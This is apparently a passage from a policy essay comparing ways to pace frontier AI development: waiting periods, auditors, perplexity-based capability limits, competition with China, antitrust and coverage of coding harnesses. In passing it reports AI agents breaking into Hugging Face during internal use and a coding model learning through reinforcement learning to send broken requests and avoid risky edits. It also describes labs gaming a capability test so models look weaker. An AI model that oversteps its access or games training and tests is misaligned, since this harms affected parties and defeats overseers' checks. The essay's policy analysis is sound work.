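OpenAI's record suggests that auditors would find problems. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned of security problems months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that executives had dismissed the warnings. An auditor who reported to an independent board committee would have given staff another way to reach people who could act on those warnings. Outside testers had also found that OpenAI did not monitor its reinforcement learning runs. More time before release would not have fixed either problem. Whether the accord fixes them depends on how much the companies let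 the auditors see.

### Limiting the pace itself

A waiting period delays every model by the same amount but doesn't slow the rate at which models improve. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development itself. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any lab from slowing down alone.

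OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the petition's wording. He had become more willing to slow down after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which he said forced the company to pause its training. In early June, before the break-in, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. These competitors are asking for a rule that would bind them too, which makes the request more credible. But a company can sincerely support a common rule and still develop AI as fast as it can until one exists.

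On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its pause on general releases, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal. Under it, labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them over time, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

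This would give evaluators time when they most need it. A fixed window is the same length for a minor update and for a major advance, whereas a lab at one of these limits would have to wait until its safeguards were good enough. Everything then depends on how labs measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, y₁ to y_N, it is:

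perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If that probability is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on a model's ability would be a minimum perplexity.

A lab can compute the measure for any checkpoint without human graders or long agent tasks, which avoids much of the work that makes time horizons slow to measure. The measure also detects small improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss.

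Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

Coding agents show why the first objection is serious. Reinforcement learning can make an agent much better at programming or hacking with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text, and a new harness doesn't change perplexity at all. A lab near the limit could also easily game the test by leaving out training text that resembles it, which would make its model look weaker than it is.

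The push towards reinforcement learning might do the most harm, because a lab at the limit could keep improving its products through the kind of training in which Cursor's model learned to send broken requests and avoid risky edits. Labs could reduce these problems by combining perplexity with hacking tests and time horizons, but then they would again depend on tests that become too easy for the best models within months.

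### The case against waiting

The most influential objection in Washington is that China would not wait. Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap, Axios reports, and US labs and officials fear that slowing down unilaterally would give China the lead. The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Suppose the best Chinese model is four months behind. A 30-day wait before every US release would cut the US lead to three months, but the lead would not shrink further because every later model would be delayed by the same 30 days. A limit that stopped US labs from improving their models would erase the lead in four months. That is why the petition asks for an international framework.

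Open-weight models from any country cause a related problem because nobody can recall them. They arguably need testing before release more than closed models do, yet the August framework does not cover them. Gan's model gives a more hopeful view of openness. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real labs publish late and keep their most valuable methods secret, so this result is weak evidence about the current market.

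Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. According to Gan, US guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint research and standards work, weighing the benefits against harm to competition. An agreement to use the same hacking test should therefore be easier to defend than one on release dates, which directly limits what customers can buy. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

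*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes legislation and regulatory guidance that would let labs cooperate on safety. A law that set the waiting period would largely avoid the problem, because the labs would not have to agree on anything. But Duball reports that in September Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. Some officials also see quick releases as a success. In March, Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council called it a blessing that labs overtake one another on some benchmark every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

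Rules can also concentrate power. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies benefit from rules that only they have read. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy about being shut out. The government would also gain power, because it would see the strongest hacking models before anyone else outside the lab and help choose which companies got them next. Published criteria would reduce the risk of favouritism, but they would not stop intelligence agencies from using early access for their own attacks.

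Waiting also delays benefits. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, so each month of delay leaves those flaws open for longer. Early access for trusted partners preserves part of this benefit for large infrastructure operators, but not for small companies without that access. A slower pace could still help customers in one way, since labs could use computing power freed from research to serve more users of existing models, as Gan points out.

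A rule also has to be checkable, because each lab gains if it secretly breaks a rule that its rivals keep. A waiting period before release is easy to check because anyone can see when a product goes on sale. But it doesn't cover the weeks or months in which a lab uses the model internally, which is when OpenAI's agents did their damage. A limit on training would cover that period, but inspectors would need to know what every lab was running on its computers. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic at the company's invitation and still could not use the internal systems freely. Labs that wanted to hide something would be far harder to inspect, and Chinese labs would be even harder.

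A common waiting period for the strongest models therefore looks like the most practical of these rules. It is easy to verify, it would shorten any lead over China only slightly, and it needs no agreed measure of intelligence beyond a test to decide which models it covers. The US already provides for such a period, but labs can decline it.

### Editors, harnesses and small developers

All five US measures apply to models, so none directly covers changes to a harness. Popular coding harnesses have 10 to 18 releases a week. If each release had to wait 30 days, 43 to 77 versions of a harness would be waiting at any time, including urgent security fixes.

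The measures can still affect a coding tool through the model it uses. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, it did so for every customer, including companies that build products on it. Restricting a lab's model doesn't help when the danger comes from the editor's own tools and permissions, or when the toolmaker runs its own model.

Toolmakers with their own models mostly fall outside the US measures. Cognition has signed neither a May agreement nor the accord. Cursor's Composer 2.5 would probably not count as state of the art under the August framework, which also excludes the open model it was built from. Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub sells Copilot, agreed to government testing in May but did not sign the accord. Cursor is a partial exception because its owner, SpaceX, also owns xAI, which signed both a May agreement and the accord.

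The accord is the measure best suited to these products, even though it adds no testing time. An auditor at SpaceX could ask how Cursor's team decides that a new checkpoint or permission setting is safe, and check whether the team follows its own procedure. That would cover hundreds of small updates without delaying any of them. But because the accord's controls apply to "models", SpaceX could exclude the Cursor editor from the audit.
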